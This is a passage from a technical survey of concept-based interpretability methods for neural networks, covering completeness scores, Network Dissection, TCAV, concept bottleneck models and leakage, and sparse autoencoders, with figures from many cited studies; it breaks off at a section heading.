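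A list can be complete even if its directions are arbitrary. Suppose a layer has two units with values u and w, and the two "concepts" are the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Apart from a constant factor, their scores are u + w and u − w. Half the sum of the scores is u and half the difference is w, so g can rebuild the activation exactly and completeness is 1. The same is true of any d directions in a layer with d units, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. Directions drawn at random almost always meet this condition.

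Bau and colleagues showed how little such a list may explain by randomly rotating the activation space of a 256-unit layer in a scene-recognition network. The new directions contain the same information as the original units, and a network that undoes the rotation gives the same answers. But after the rotation, 80% fewer concepts from the fixed vocabulary matched at least one direction.

Far fewer than d directions can be enough if they capture most of the activation. Kůr and colleagues prove that if g rebuilds the activation with a typical error of r, and the rest of the network magnifies differences by at most a factor of L, then the typical error in the output is at most L × r. In their tests on ResNet-50, an image network, the actual error was between a tenth and a quarter of this limit, mainly because the lost parts of the activation had little effect on the rest of the network. The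 theorem also applies to PCA directions, which aren't chosen for their meaning, and Kůr and colleagues note that the meaning of the concepts has to be evaluated separately. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) likewise argues that a completeness score doesn't measure whether a representation is interpretable.

Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a list is complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain. But the list may only be unintelligible because the search found unhelpful directions. In the rotation experiment, the rotated directions make little sense, even though many of the original units in the same layer match ordinary words.

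### A missing concept or a missing interaction

The XOR network outputs 1 when exactly one of the concepts a and b is present. If the list contains both, completeness is 1, because g and h can combine the scores in any way. No concept is missing, but the best weighted sum of a and b is a constant and explains nothing, because a weighted sum can't express the interaction between them. If the list contains only a, completeness is 0, because knowing a doesn't help predict the output, and changing the form of the explanation can't fix that.

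Researchers can try to distinguish these two cases by fitting both a flexible function g and a weighted sum to the same concept scores. If both fail, the list probably lacks a concept. If only the weighted sum fails, the concepts interact. The test isn't conclusive, because g may compute an interaction that the network never computes, much as a flexible probe can. Keeping h fixed helps only partly, since g could still compute the answer and pass h an activation that produces it.

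Concepts can also be relevant even if their completeness score is low. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a network computes the XOR of m concepts, any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0. If someone added the concepts one at a time, the score would stay at 0 until the last one. ConceptSHAP would give each concept a credit of 1/m, which correctly treats them all as equally necessary.

TCAV can miss such concepts. The function a + b − 2ab has the same outputs as XOR, and its slope with respect to a is 1 − 2b. Among inputs with an output of 1, the slope is positive when only a is present and negative when only b is. If these two cases are equally common, the TCAV score is 0.5, the value at which TCAV discards a concept.

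Interactions also affect how credit for a single prediction adds up. Kůr and colleagues compare three ways of assigning it: adding a concept to an empty list (insertion), removing it from the full list (occlusion), and multiplying its score by the gradient. If the output is a weighted sum of the concept scores, all three give the same credits, which add up to the output apart from a constant. For XOR with both concepts present, insertion gives each concept +1 and occlusion gives each −1, so the credits add up to 2 or −2, although the output is 0.

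Kůr and colleagues prove that, for smooth functions, the typical gap between the credits and the output is at most M√E‖C‖⁴, where M limits how fast the gradient can change, ‖C‖ is the length of the vector of concept scores and E is an average over inputs. From this they derive a limit on the total error. In their test with a non-linear g, that limit was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, so it would rarely help to decide whether to trust the credits.

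### Matching units to a fixed vocabulary

Researchers can make sure that every concept in a list has a name by starting with concepts that people have already named. Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, compares each unit of an image network with 1,197 concepts that people have marked in pictures, mostly pixel by pixel. It finds the places where the unit is most active (the top 0.5% across all the pictures) and compares them with the places where people marked each concept. The score for a concept is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area that either covers. If a unit's highest score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept with that score.

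This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticises Bau and colleagues for not justifying the threshold, and notes that even their best examples score at most 0.30. In ResNet, the network they rated most interpretable, only a small fraction of units pass 0.04. Bau and colleagues had already noted that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not the accuracy of any particular unit's label.

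Counts of matched concepts can also mislead readers about how many units match a concept. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier match 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several units can match the same concept, so the total of 93 concepts doesn't determine the share of units that match any.

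Human ratings give a better idea of that share. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) showed people the image patches that most activated each unit of AlexNet, an early image network. People could describe 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the original evaluation, compared with 91% of the descriptions people wrote. So the method gave an acceptable label to about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. In the first layer, only about 22% of units got an acceptable label, largely because the vocabulary had too few words for simple colours and textures.

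### Describing a neuron with several concepts

A single label may fail to describe a neuron because the neuron responds to several things. Methods that label neurons usually look only at the inputs that activate them most, but those inputs account for little of a neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off each neuron in ResNet-50 in turn and measured how the network's performance changed on 50,000 pictures. On average, the 100 pictures that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% of pictures accounted for 31%.

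The method describes each neuron's activation over all the pictures as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. A separate model, trained on pictures and text, estimates the probability that each concept is present in each picture. The method then selects the few concepts that best predict the neuron's activation. One neuron responded strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Methods that used only its strongest activations had missed the weaker response.

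Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions by using them to predict activations on new pictures. For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.12 for Network Dissection. A correlation of 0.38 means the description accounts for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Across five networks, the average correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.50.

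They also replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured the effect on the network's error. On a scale where 1 is a perfect replacement and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average, the descriptions scored 0.07. No earlier method scored above about 0.02.

A larger vocabulary seems to help. Descriptions that used only the names of the picture categories had a correlation of 0.29. Adding thousands of English nouns and replacing human labels with estimated ones raised it to 0.38. Oikarinen and Weng think some of the gain may come from using similar models to write and test the descriptions, although the advantage remained when they tested with a different kind of model. The scores could be low because the descriptions lack concepts, because they lack interactions between concepts, or because of errors in judging which concepts a picture contains. Fitting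 a flexible function to the same concept probabilities would help separate these causes.

### How the pictures affect the explanation

A concept explanation also depends on the labelled pictures used to produce it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier separately with two sets of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. They first used a simple method that predicts the classifier's answer from a weighted sum of the concepts in a picture. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

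Network Dissection gave 60 of the 123 neurons compared very different labels depending on whether it used the ADE20k or Pascal dataset. It labeled one neuron a pool-table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal. TCAV's concept vectors also differed between the datasets. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two versions of each vector was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, even though the vectors identified their concepts fairly well within each dataset.

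Some of the difference between the vectors is unsurprising because the best vector for reading a concept depends on what else appears in the pictures, as the example with stripes and grass showed. Two different vectors can therefore both read the concept well. But TCAV measures the network's sensitivity along these vectors, so its conclusions may also change with the pictures. The two datasets differ considerably. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to pictures like those used to produce it, and recommend using pictures similar to the network's training data.

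### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the answer

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and then infers the room. To test whether this is plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise the concepts from an image network's activations. They scored each classifier by average precision, which measures how reliably it ranks pictures with the concept above pictures without it, and adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Network Dissection's vocabulary and 37.5% for the scenes those concepts are supposed to explain. For a dataset of birds, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

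"Bathroom" scored 43%, and the five main concepts in its explanation all scored lower, from 40% for "toilet" to 10% for "screen door". This makes it doubtful that the network infers the room from those objects. It could instead recognise the room from some other cue that tends to appear with them.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the concepts, because the scene scores come from a network trained specifically to recognise scenes, while the concept scores come from linear classifiers on existing activations. Using activations from a scene network made no significant difference, but non-linear classifiers might have done better. A network can also combine many unreliable cues into a reliable answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless treat easy recognition as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation.

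### How many concepts people can use

Longer lists are usually more complete but harder to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture and then guess which of four scenes the network had predicted. Participants saw a running total of the explanation's score for each scene, based on the concepts they had marked.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures only |
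|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of present concepts that people recognised | 72% | 61% | 57% | – |
| Median time per picture | 17 s | 28 s | 46 s | 12 s |
| Correct guesses of the network's answer | 65% | 63% | 64% | 60% |

The study used only pictures for which the explanation gives the network's answer if someone marks every concept correctly. People would therefore have guessed correctly 100% of the time with perfect marking, but their errors in recognising concepts reduced this to about 64%. People who instead looked at ten example pictures for each scene guessed nearly as well and much more quickly.

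When participants could choose between more accurate and simpler explanations, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32. This limit is based mainly on stated preferences, since participants guessed the network's answer about equally well with 8 concepts and with 32. The participants were online workers with little knowledge of machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

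### When a small combination of concepts is enough

The completeness score allows g to be as complicated as necessary, but a person needs a simple rule. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study when a small decision tree can approximate a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers. Each question in the tree must come from a class H of simple concepts, and the tree's depth is the largest number of questions it asks about any input. They define three properties:

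- **Approximable.** For every distribution of inputs and every error ε above zero, some finite tree disagrees with the classifier on at most a share ε of inputs.
- **Interpretable.** There is one function f such that, for every distribution, a tree of depth f(ε) achieves error ε whenever ε is small enough. How small it has to be can depend on the distribution.
- **Uniformly interpretable.** There is one function f such that a tree of depth f(ε) achieves error ε for every distribution and every ε up to 1.

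The main theorem requires H to have a finite VC dimension, so there is a limit to how many inputs the concepts in H can divide in every possible way. For straight cuts across a plane, the limit is three points. Under this condition, a classifier is either not approximable, approximable but not interpretable, or uniformly interpretable at a constant depth. In the last case, one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of error, so no interpretable classifier needs deeper trees as the permitted error ε shrinks. If the VC dimension is infinite, the required depth may grow, but no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε.

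Bressan and colleagues illustrate the three cases with a classifier that outputs "yes" for points inside a circle. If the tree can use only vertical cuts, it can't distinguish points directly above one another, so the circle is not approximable. If the tree can use cuts at any angle, the circle is approximable, but the tree needs more and more cuts as the inputs get closer to the edge. If no inputs lie in a narrow band just outside the circle, a polygon with its edges in the band separates the two classes perfectly. For a band one tenth as wide as the circle's radius, eight cuts are enough.

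The proof starts from trees that do only slightly better than a coin flip. Suppose trees of some fixed depth can do this for every distribution. A theorem from game theory then guarantees a weighted mixture of these trees whose majority vote is correct on every input in any finite set. Because the VC dimension is finite, a limited number of trees from the mixture can replace it, and stacking them gives a single tree of constant depth. If no fixed depth works for every distribution, then for every depth there is a distribution on which trees of that depth fail. For any function f, a suitable mixture of these distributions then needs deeper trees than f allows, even at arbitrarily small errors, so the classifier is not interpretable.

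For a finite list of m concepts, the middle case cannot occur. If two inputs have the same concepts but different answers, no tree can get both right, so the classifier is not approximable and the list lacks a concept. Otherwise, a tree that tests all m concepts is always right. An interaction between concepts makes the tree deeper but does not prevent an exact explanation.

A tree of constant depth can still be too large for anyone to read, and the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find it. A tree for the XOR of 20 concepts has to test all 20, so it has more than a million leaves. Tree size is also an imperfect measure of how hard a rule is to understand, because this rule can be described briefly in English as "yes if an odd number of the 20 concepts are present." If the vocabulary included that description as a concept, the tree would need only one test.

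## Networks built to decide through human concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Unlike the networks discussed so far, it is trained to use human concepts. Its first stage scores the input for each concept on a fixed list, and its second stage computes the answer from those scores alone, often as a weighted sum. To detect melanoma, for example, the first stage might score a photograph of skin for dots and streaks, which doctors look for during screening. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues explain in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) that a doctor can then check whether the streaks are really there and whether the model correctly treats them as evidence for or against melanoma. The doctor can also correct a wrong score, and the second stage will recompute the answer.

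This design lets researchers test whether a list of human concepts is adequate for a task. If the list lacks something the task needs, the model should be less accurate than an ordinary network, much as an incomplete list gets a low completeness score. If the model is just as accurate despite the incomplete list, the missing information must be passing through the concept scores in some other way, which researchers call leakage.

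Accuracy can also drop when no concept is missing, because a second stage that is a weighted sum can't express interactions such as XOR, and the first stage can get concepts wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues built a test in which models check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain all nine digits. These concepts are all a model needs, and a weighted sum with a threshold can check that all 27 hold. But if the first stage gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model rejects 24% of valid boards.

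Much of the evidence comes from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It appears in 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed, although some of its concept labels are wrong or missing. In the most common version, each species has its own profile of 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that this guarantees the concepts are enough to identify the species. Good results on CUB are therefore weak evidence about the concept lists people would draw up for a new task.

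### How a score of 0.62 can give away the answer

Suppose a model has to tell two species of tern apart, and the only concept on its list is "red bill". Both species have red bills, so the concept doesn't distinguish them. But the first stage could give a score of 0.62 to every tern of species A and 0.60 to every tern of species B. Both scores count as "present", so the first stage labels every bill correctly. If the second stage then computes 100 × score − 61, the result is +1 for species A and −1 for species B, which is enough to classify every bird correctly.

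The resulting explanation, that the model recognised the species by its red bill, would be false. Correcting the score would also cause errors. If a user confirms that a bill is red by setting the score to 1, the second stage computes 39 and outputs "species A" with high confidence, whatever the bird's species.

The mutual information I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. A concept's score leaks information about the answer if I(score; answer) is greater than I(concept; answer). If the two terns are equally common, the concept provides 0 bits about the species and its score provides 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

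Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents this leak, because both terns then get a 1. A model that does this is called hard, and one that passes on graded scores is called soft. A hard model could still leak by marking the bills of species B as "not red", but those mistakes would be visible, and training on the concept labels penalises them. But rounding also discards scores that express real uncertainty, such as 0.6 for a blurred bill. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports that hard models were slightly less accurate than soft ones, with 67.3% against 67.5% on CUB and 38.0% against 39.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object.

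Leakage also depends on how developers train the two stages. In joint training, they minimise a weighted sum of the concept and answer errors, so the first stage can lower the total by encoding hints about the answer in its scores. In sequential training, the first stage learns only to predict concepts, but the second stage then learns from those scores and can use any hints they contain. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels. Every red bill is labelled 1, so the second stage never learns to treat scores of 0.60 and 0.62 differently.

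### Shuffled labels and random words

Park tested for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a lorry might get the labels of a rose. The labels then contained no information about the pictures or the answers. After this training, a model that depends on what its concepts mean should do no better than guessing, which scores 1% on CIFAR-100. A hard model scored 1.0%, but a label-free model scored 65.3%, compared with 64.8% when trained on the correct labels.

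Label-free models don't need people to label concepts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to write the list of concepts. CLIP, a network that places pictures and texts in the same space, then estimates how well each concept matches each picture. The first stage learns to reproduce these estimates, and the second takes a weighted sum of the first stage's outputs. The method normally discards concepts that the first stage can't learn. This check would have removed every shuffled concept, so Park had to switch it off. The full method would therefore have detected the shuffling through this check, but not through its accuracy.

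Park also replaced the models' concept scores with the correct values, as determined using CLIP. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with 10 kinds of object, making 50 of 143 such corrections raised the hard model's accuracy from 87% to 89% but lowered the label-free model's from 87% to 78%. The test itself may have caused some of that drop, since a label-free model has no natural "present" and "absent" values to set.

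Random vocabularies give similar results. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) compared concepts written by a language model with the same number of random dictionary phrases. They scored each phrase by the similarity between CLIP's representations of the phrase and the picture, and the second stage was a weighted sum of these scores. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a weighted sum fitted directly to CLIP's representation of the picture, without concepts.

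| Pictures | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Written by a language model | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 (human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

Choosing relevant concepts adds at most 2.5 percentage points on the three sets of everyday objects, but 13 points on the birds. Bird species differ in small details, and random phrases may be less likely to capture them.

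Random phrases work because CLIP describes each picture with 512 numbers, and every concept score is a weighted sum of those numbers. The scores for 512 different phrases are therefore almost always enough to recover all the numbers. Using fewer phrases loses some information, but often little that the task needs. On CIFAR-10, 64 random phrases were enough for 90% accuracy.

When a concept bottleneck model computes both its concept scores and its decision as weighted sums, the two steps are equivalent to a single weighted sum. The model is then an ordinary linear classifier with concept names attached to an intermediate step. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem. On a dataset with 100 kinds of object, such models reached more than 85% accuracy when the concepts were terms from Roman law, and also when they were meaningless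 strings such as "yeoxs".

Putting a max(0, ·) step inside the first stage prevents this collapse. Irrelevant concepts then lower the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to roughly 60%. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so a non-linear first stage reduces leakage but does not stop it.

Using fewer concepts for each decision also reduces leakage. Wang and Paschke spread the concepts over a decision tree, so that each answer depends mainly on those along one path. With this design, random phrases reached only 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while relevant concepts reached 91.6%. The gap was smaller on TinyImageNet, at 64.9% and 70.8%. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, likewise found that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage, but that models with random words still do much better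 than guessing.

Limiting the number of concepts offers no protection if the concept labels reveal the class. De Santis and colleagues examined a method that checks for each concept only in pictures of the classes it was written for. With random words as concepts, the method was nearly as accurate as an ordinary network on CUB while using only one or two concepts per decision. A word that is marked as present only in pictures of one species is almost another name for that species. When they checked for every concept in every picture, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts.

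### When a language model writes the list

Language models can easily write long lists of concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which developers ask a language model for concepts that describe each class and then filter the replies. The paper's filter removes long phrases, phrases too similar to the name of a class, and near-duplicates. For CIFAR-100, it reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26 to 17.

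Some concepts that survive such filters are useless. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists examples from published vocabularies for bird photographs, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice". De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts for pictures of skin. In tests on four networks, *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that general lists, not written for any particular task, gave accuracy 2 to 3 percentage points higher than lists written by a language model.

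The explanations also depend on which list of concepts the language model produces. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that when GPT-3 wrote a new list for ImageNet, a set of 1,000 kinds of object, accuracy fell only from 71.95% to 71.89%. But the concepts behind a decision, and their weights, could be quite different. Comparing accuracy therefore can't show which of the two explanations is better.

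Models with these lists are usually less accurate than ordinary networks, especially when each decision has to rest on a few concepts. De Santis and colleagues compared models in which an average of five concepts made up 95% of the total contribution to a class's score. The label-free model was 58.1% accurate on CUB and 62.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% and 76.2% for the ordinary networks. The label-free model's accuracy rose to 71.1% and 69.1% when averaged over limits from 5 to 30 concepts, so part of the gap comes from the limit on the number of concepts rather than from the vocabulary. Some of the accuracy regained with a looser limit probably comes from leakage, because models given random words also become more accurate when they can use more of them.

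Tapli and colleagues tried to close the gap by training the second stage to imitate an ordinary classifier. This raised accuracy on their 100 kinds of object from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the ordinary classifier. On pictures of places, the improved model scored 35.4% and the ordinary classifier 47.3%. They caution that models trained this way still need to be checked for leakage.

Missing concepts may not be the main reason for such gaps. In Park's tests on CIFAR-100, the hard model had an accuracy of 62.0% with its own judgements of the 892 concepts, and 75.1% when it received CLIP's yes-or-no judgements instead. So the first stage's errors in judging concepts, rather than gaps in the list, lowered accuracy by at least 13 percentage points. The 75.1% may overstate how well the vocabulary works, since CLIP's judgements could contain hints about the class that the concepts don't.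 The list of 892 concepts is also far longer than most people would be willing to read.

### Whether leakage voids the explanation

Many researchers treat leakage as a defect. They consider an explanation sound only if a concept's score contains no more information about the answer, or about other concepts, than the concept itself does. Otherwise, a reader can't reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts, and correcting a concept may have unpredictable effects. De Santis and colleagues left one leaky model out of their comparison because they considered it "effectively a black-box".

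Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this standard makes concept models impractical. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Without leakage, a model with an incomplete list can't be accurate. To show this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained model, which leaks very little, was 47.6% accurate, while a model with a deliberate route for other information reached 73.3% and recognised the 22 concepts about equally well.

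The deliberate route is a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers (500 in this case) that the first stage passes to the second alongside the concept scores. In the tern example, the score for "red bill" could then be 1 for both species, while a number in the side channel distinguished them. The explanation would correctly show that the bill doesn't determine the species, and confirming that the bill is red wouldn't harm the prediction. With a side channel, the concepts keep their meaning but explain only part of the answer. Tapli and colleagues object that people can't interpret the rest.

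Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let Y be the answer, X the input, C the true concepts, Ĉ their scores and R the side channel. I(A; B | D) is the information that B provides about A to someone who already knows D.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The side channel contains everything in the input that helps predict the answer and that the concepts lack.
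- **Localisation:** I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where C₋ᵢ means all the concepts except concept i. What concept i contributes to the answer is in its own score, and the side channel doesn't duplicate it.

A model can satisfy both conditions and still not use its concept scores, for instance if the side channel is large and the second stage learns to use little else. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained such a model in the usual way, correcting its concepts didn't improve its answers. With an added penalty for wrong answers when all the concept scores have their true values, corrections worked well and the model was still accurate.

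Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that this model uses concepts in much the same way as the one that hardly leaks. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts in both models. Two models without a side channel, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. But this overlap doesn't measure how much of the answer the concepts explain, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. The side channel must matter a lot, since the model with it was 26 percentage points more accurate.

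Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. This confuses the model's prediction with the correct answer. If a hard model has no side channel, a reader can work out its prediction exactly from the concept values and the weights. An incomplete list makes the prediction wrong more often, but the explanation is still complete. Leakage does void the claim that the concepts account for the whole decision, though people may still be able to use the concepts to correct the model.

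### When a correct correction does harm

The more modest claim also has problems. In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting a concept can increase a model's error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author, had already described benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for corrections to work.

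Suppose, for example, that the answer is whether a bird's bill is red, and that half of all birds have red bills. The first stage gives the wrong score for a random 10% of birds, but a number in the side channel indicates which scores are wrong. The second stage reverses those scores, so the model is always right. Both conditions hold exactly, because the concept alone determines the answer, and anyone who knows the side channel can work out the concept from its score. If a user corrects every wrong score, the side channel still marks those scores as wrong, so the second stage reverses them and accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

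Verghese and colleagues measured such harm on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty worked as intended when users corrected all 50, leaving the average error slightly lower than before any corrections. But people will usually correct only a few. The researchers corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, and in 91.2% of them the average error rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy.

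Most of the remaining harm was very small. The largest increase in error along an order averaged 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty alone and 0.0004 with both. Harm was greater and more common when the list of concepts explained less of the task.

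## Lists of features learned from the network itself

People and language models can leave out important concepts when they write a list. The automatic search by Yeh and colleagues avoids this, but a list can be complete even if its directions mean nothing. A sparse autoencoder also learns its list from the network's activations, without any labels, but it allows only a few entries to be active on any one input. Researchers hope that a long list with this property will match the network's own features.

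### More features than dimensions

Single neurons make a poor list of features because many of them respond to several unrelated things, like the ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both snowmobiles and dog-like animals. A common explanation is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature then can't have its own neuron, or even a direction at right angles to all the others.

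*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case of superposition, two features in one dimension. Suppose a unit's value is h = a − b, where a and b are each 1 on 1% of inputs, independently, and 0 otherwise. A positive h indicates a and a negative h indicates b, so we can estimate a as max(0, h) and b as max(0, −h). These estimates are wrong only when both features are present, on one input in 10,000, and they explain 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear estimates explain only half, because a rise in a has the same effect on h as a fall in b.

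Superposition therefore works well when features are rarely active together. But neurons that respond to several things aren't proof of superposition, because rotating a layer whose features are all at right angles also produces them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from z:

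z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and these directions are the entries of the learned list. The number zᵢ is the strength of entry i, so the reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose strengths aren't zero. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + S(z)

where S is a penalty for using many entries or large strengths. In a popular version called TopK, σ keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed.

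The limit on active entries makes some lists better than others. Raising it makes the reconstruction more accurate but leaves the reader with more to interpret. Setting it too low encourages entries that mix features which often occur together. Penalizing the total strength of the active entries also makes their strengths too small, even when their directions are correct.

These lists can be very long, with up to 33.5 million entries in Anthropic's lists for Claude 3 Sonnet. The method avoids a vocabulary chosen in advance, but the lists are still finite, and the reconstruction is still linear because it is a sum of directions.

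### People or models still have to name the entries

The entries are numbered but not named. To label one, a person or a language model usually reads the texts that activate it most and describes what they have in common. Researchers can then test whether a language model can use the description to predict where else the entry is active.

People can find patterns this way even for directions chosen at random. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a unit of the language network BERT, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Automated scores have a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept parts of some sparse autoencoders at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. Descriptions of these autoencoders'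 entries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders.

Networks trained on chess games provide a better test, because researchers know the position on the board. The best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1 for covering the properties of the board, compared with 0.11 on a network with random weights, so they had found real information about the board. Linear probes trained with labels scored 0.98, which shows that the autoencoders missed much of the information the network held.

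Probes also tend to be better at detecting a concept that someone has already named, but a learned list can reveal one that nobody thought to name. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions but had learned to rely on gender. A person read the 67 entries that most affected its decisions and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Even with imperfect labels, this raised accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random entries made no difference.

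### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder fails to rebuild, x − x̂, its dark matter. Longer lists of features reduce it, but the reduction seems to stop early, which wouldn't happen if dark matter consisted only of features missing from the list. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, the unexplained share of the variance follows the fitted curve 0.186 + 2.708 × m^(−0.317), where m is the number of entries in the list. This gives 31% for 16,000 entries and 22% for a million, and the curve never falls below 18.6%. That lower limit is extrapolated from the lists researchers have trained, so it doesn't prove that every possible list would leave that much unexplained.

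In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) divided the error into a linear error, which a fitted linear function predicts from the activation, and a nonlinear error, which is the remainder. The linear function explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the sparse autoencoder. In the middle layers they studied most closely, longer lists with the same number of active entries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance.

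Most of the nonlinear error doesn't seem to come from features that a longer list would include. When Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries were harder to interpret. Searching for a better combination of the existing entries reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the nonlinear part. These results suggest that some of what the list misses can't be represented as a sum of a few directions. The evidence is indirect, though, because the nonlinear error is whatever a linear function of the activation can't predict, and that could have several causes.

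Both parts of the error affect the network's predictions. When Engels and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, the model became worse at predicting text, and restoring either part of the error recovered some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Papers usually report such damage as "loss recovered", which compares it with the damage from removing the activation. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is 3.0 normally, 3.2 when reconstructions replace the activation and 13.0 when zeros do. The loss recovered is (13.0 − 3.2)/(13.0 − 3.0), or 98%. If replacing the activation with its average gives a loss of 5.0, the same reconstructions recover only 90%. Shi and colleagues warn that papers use both baselines, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

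The share of variance explained is also an unreliable measure of how much a component affects the model's answers. In a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance in a model's representation of a concept accounted for most of the representation's effect on the answers. Swapping this component for another concept's put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the representation was swapped instead. If a reconstruction explains 80% of the variance, the missing 20% could therefore matter a lot or very little.

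### Entries that split and entries with holes

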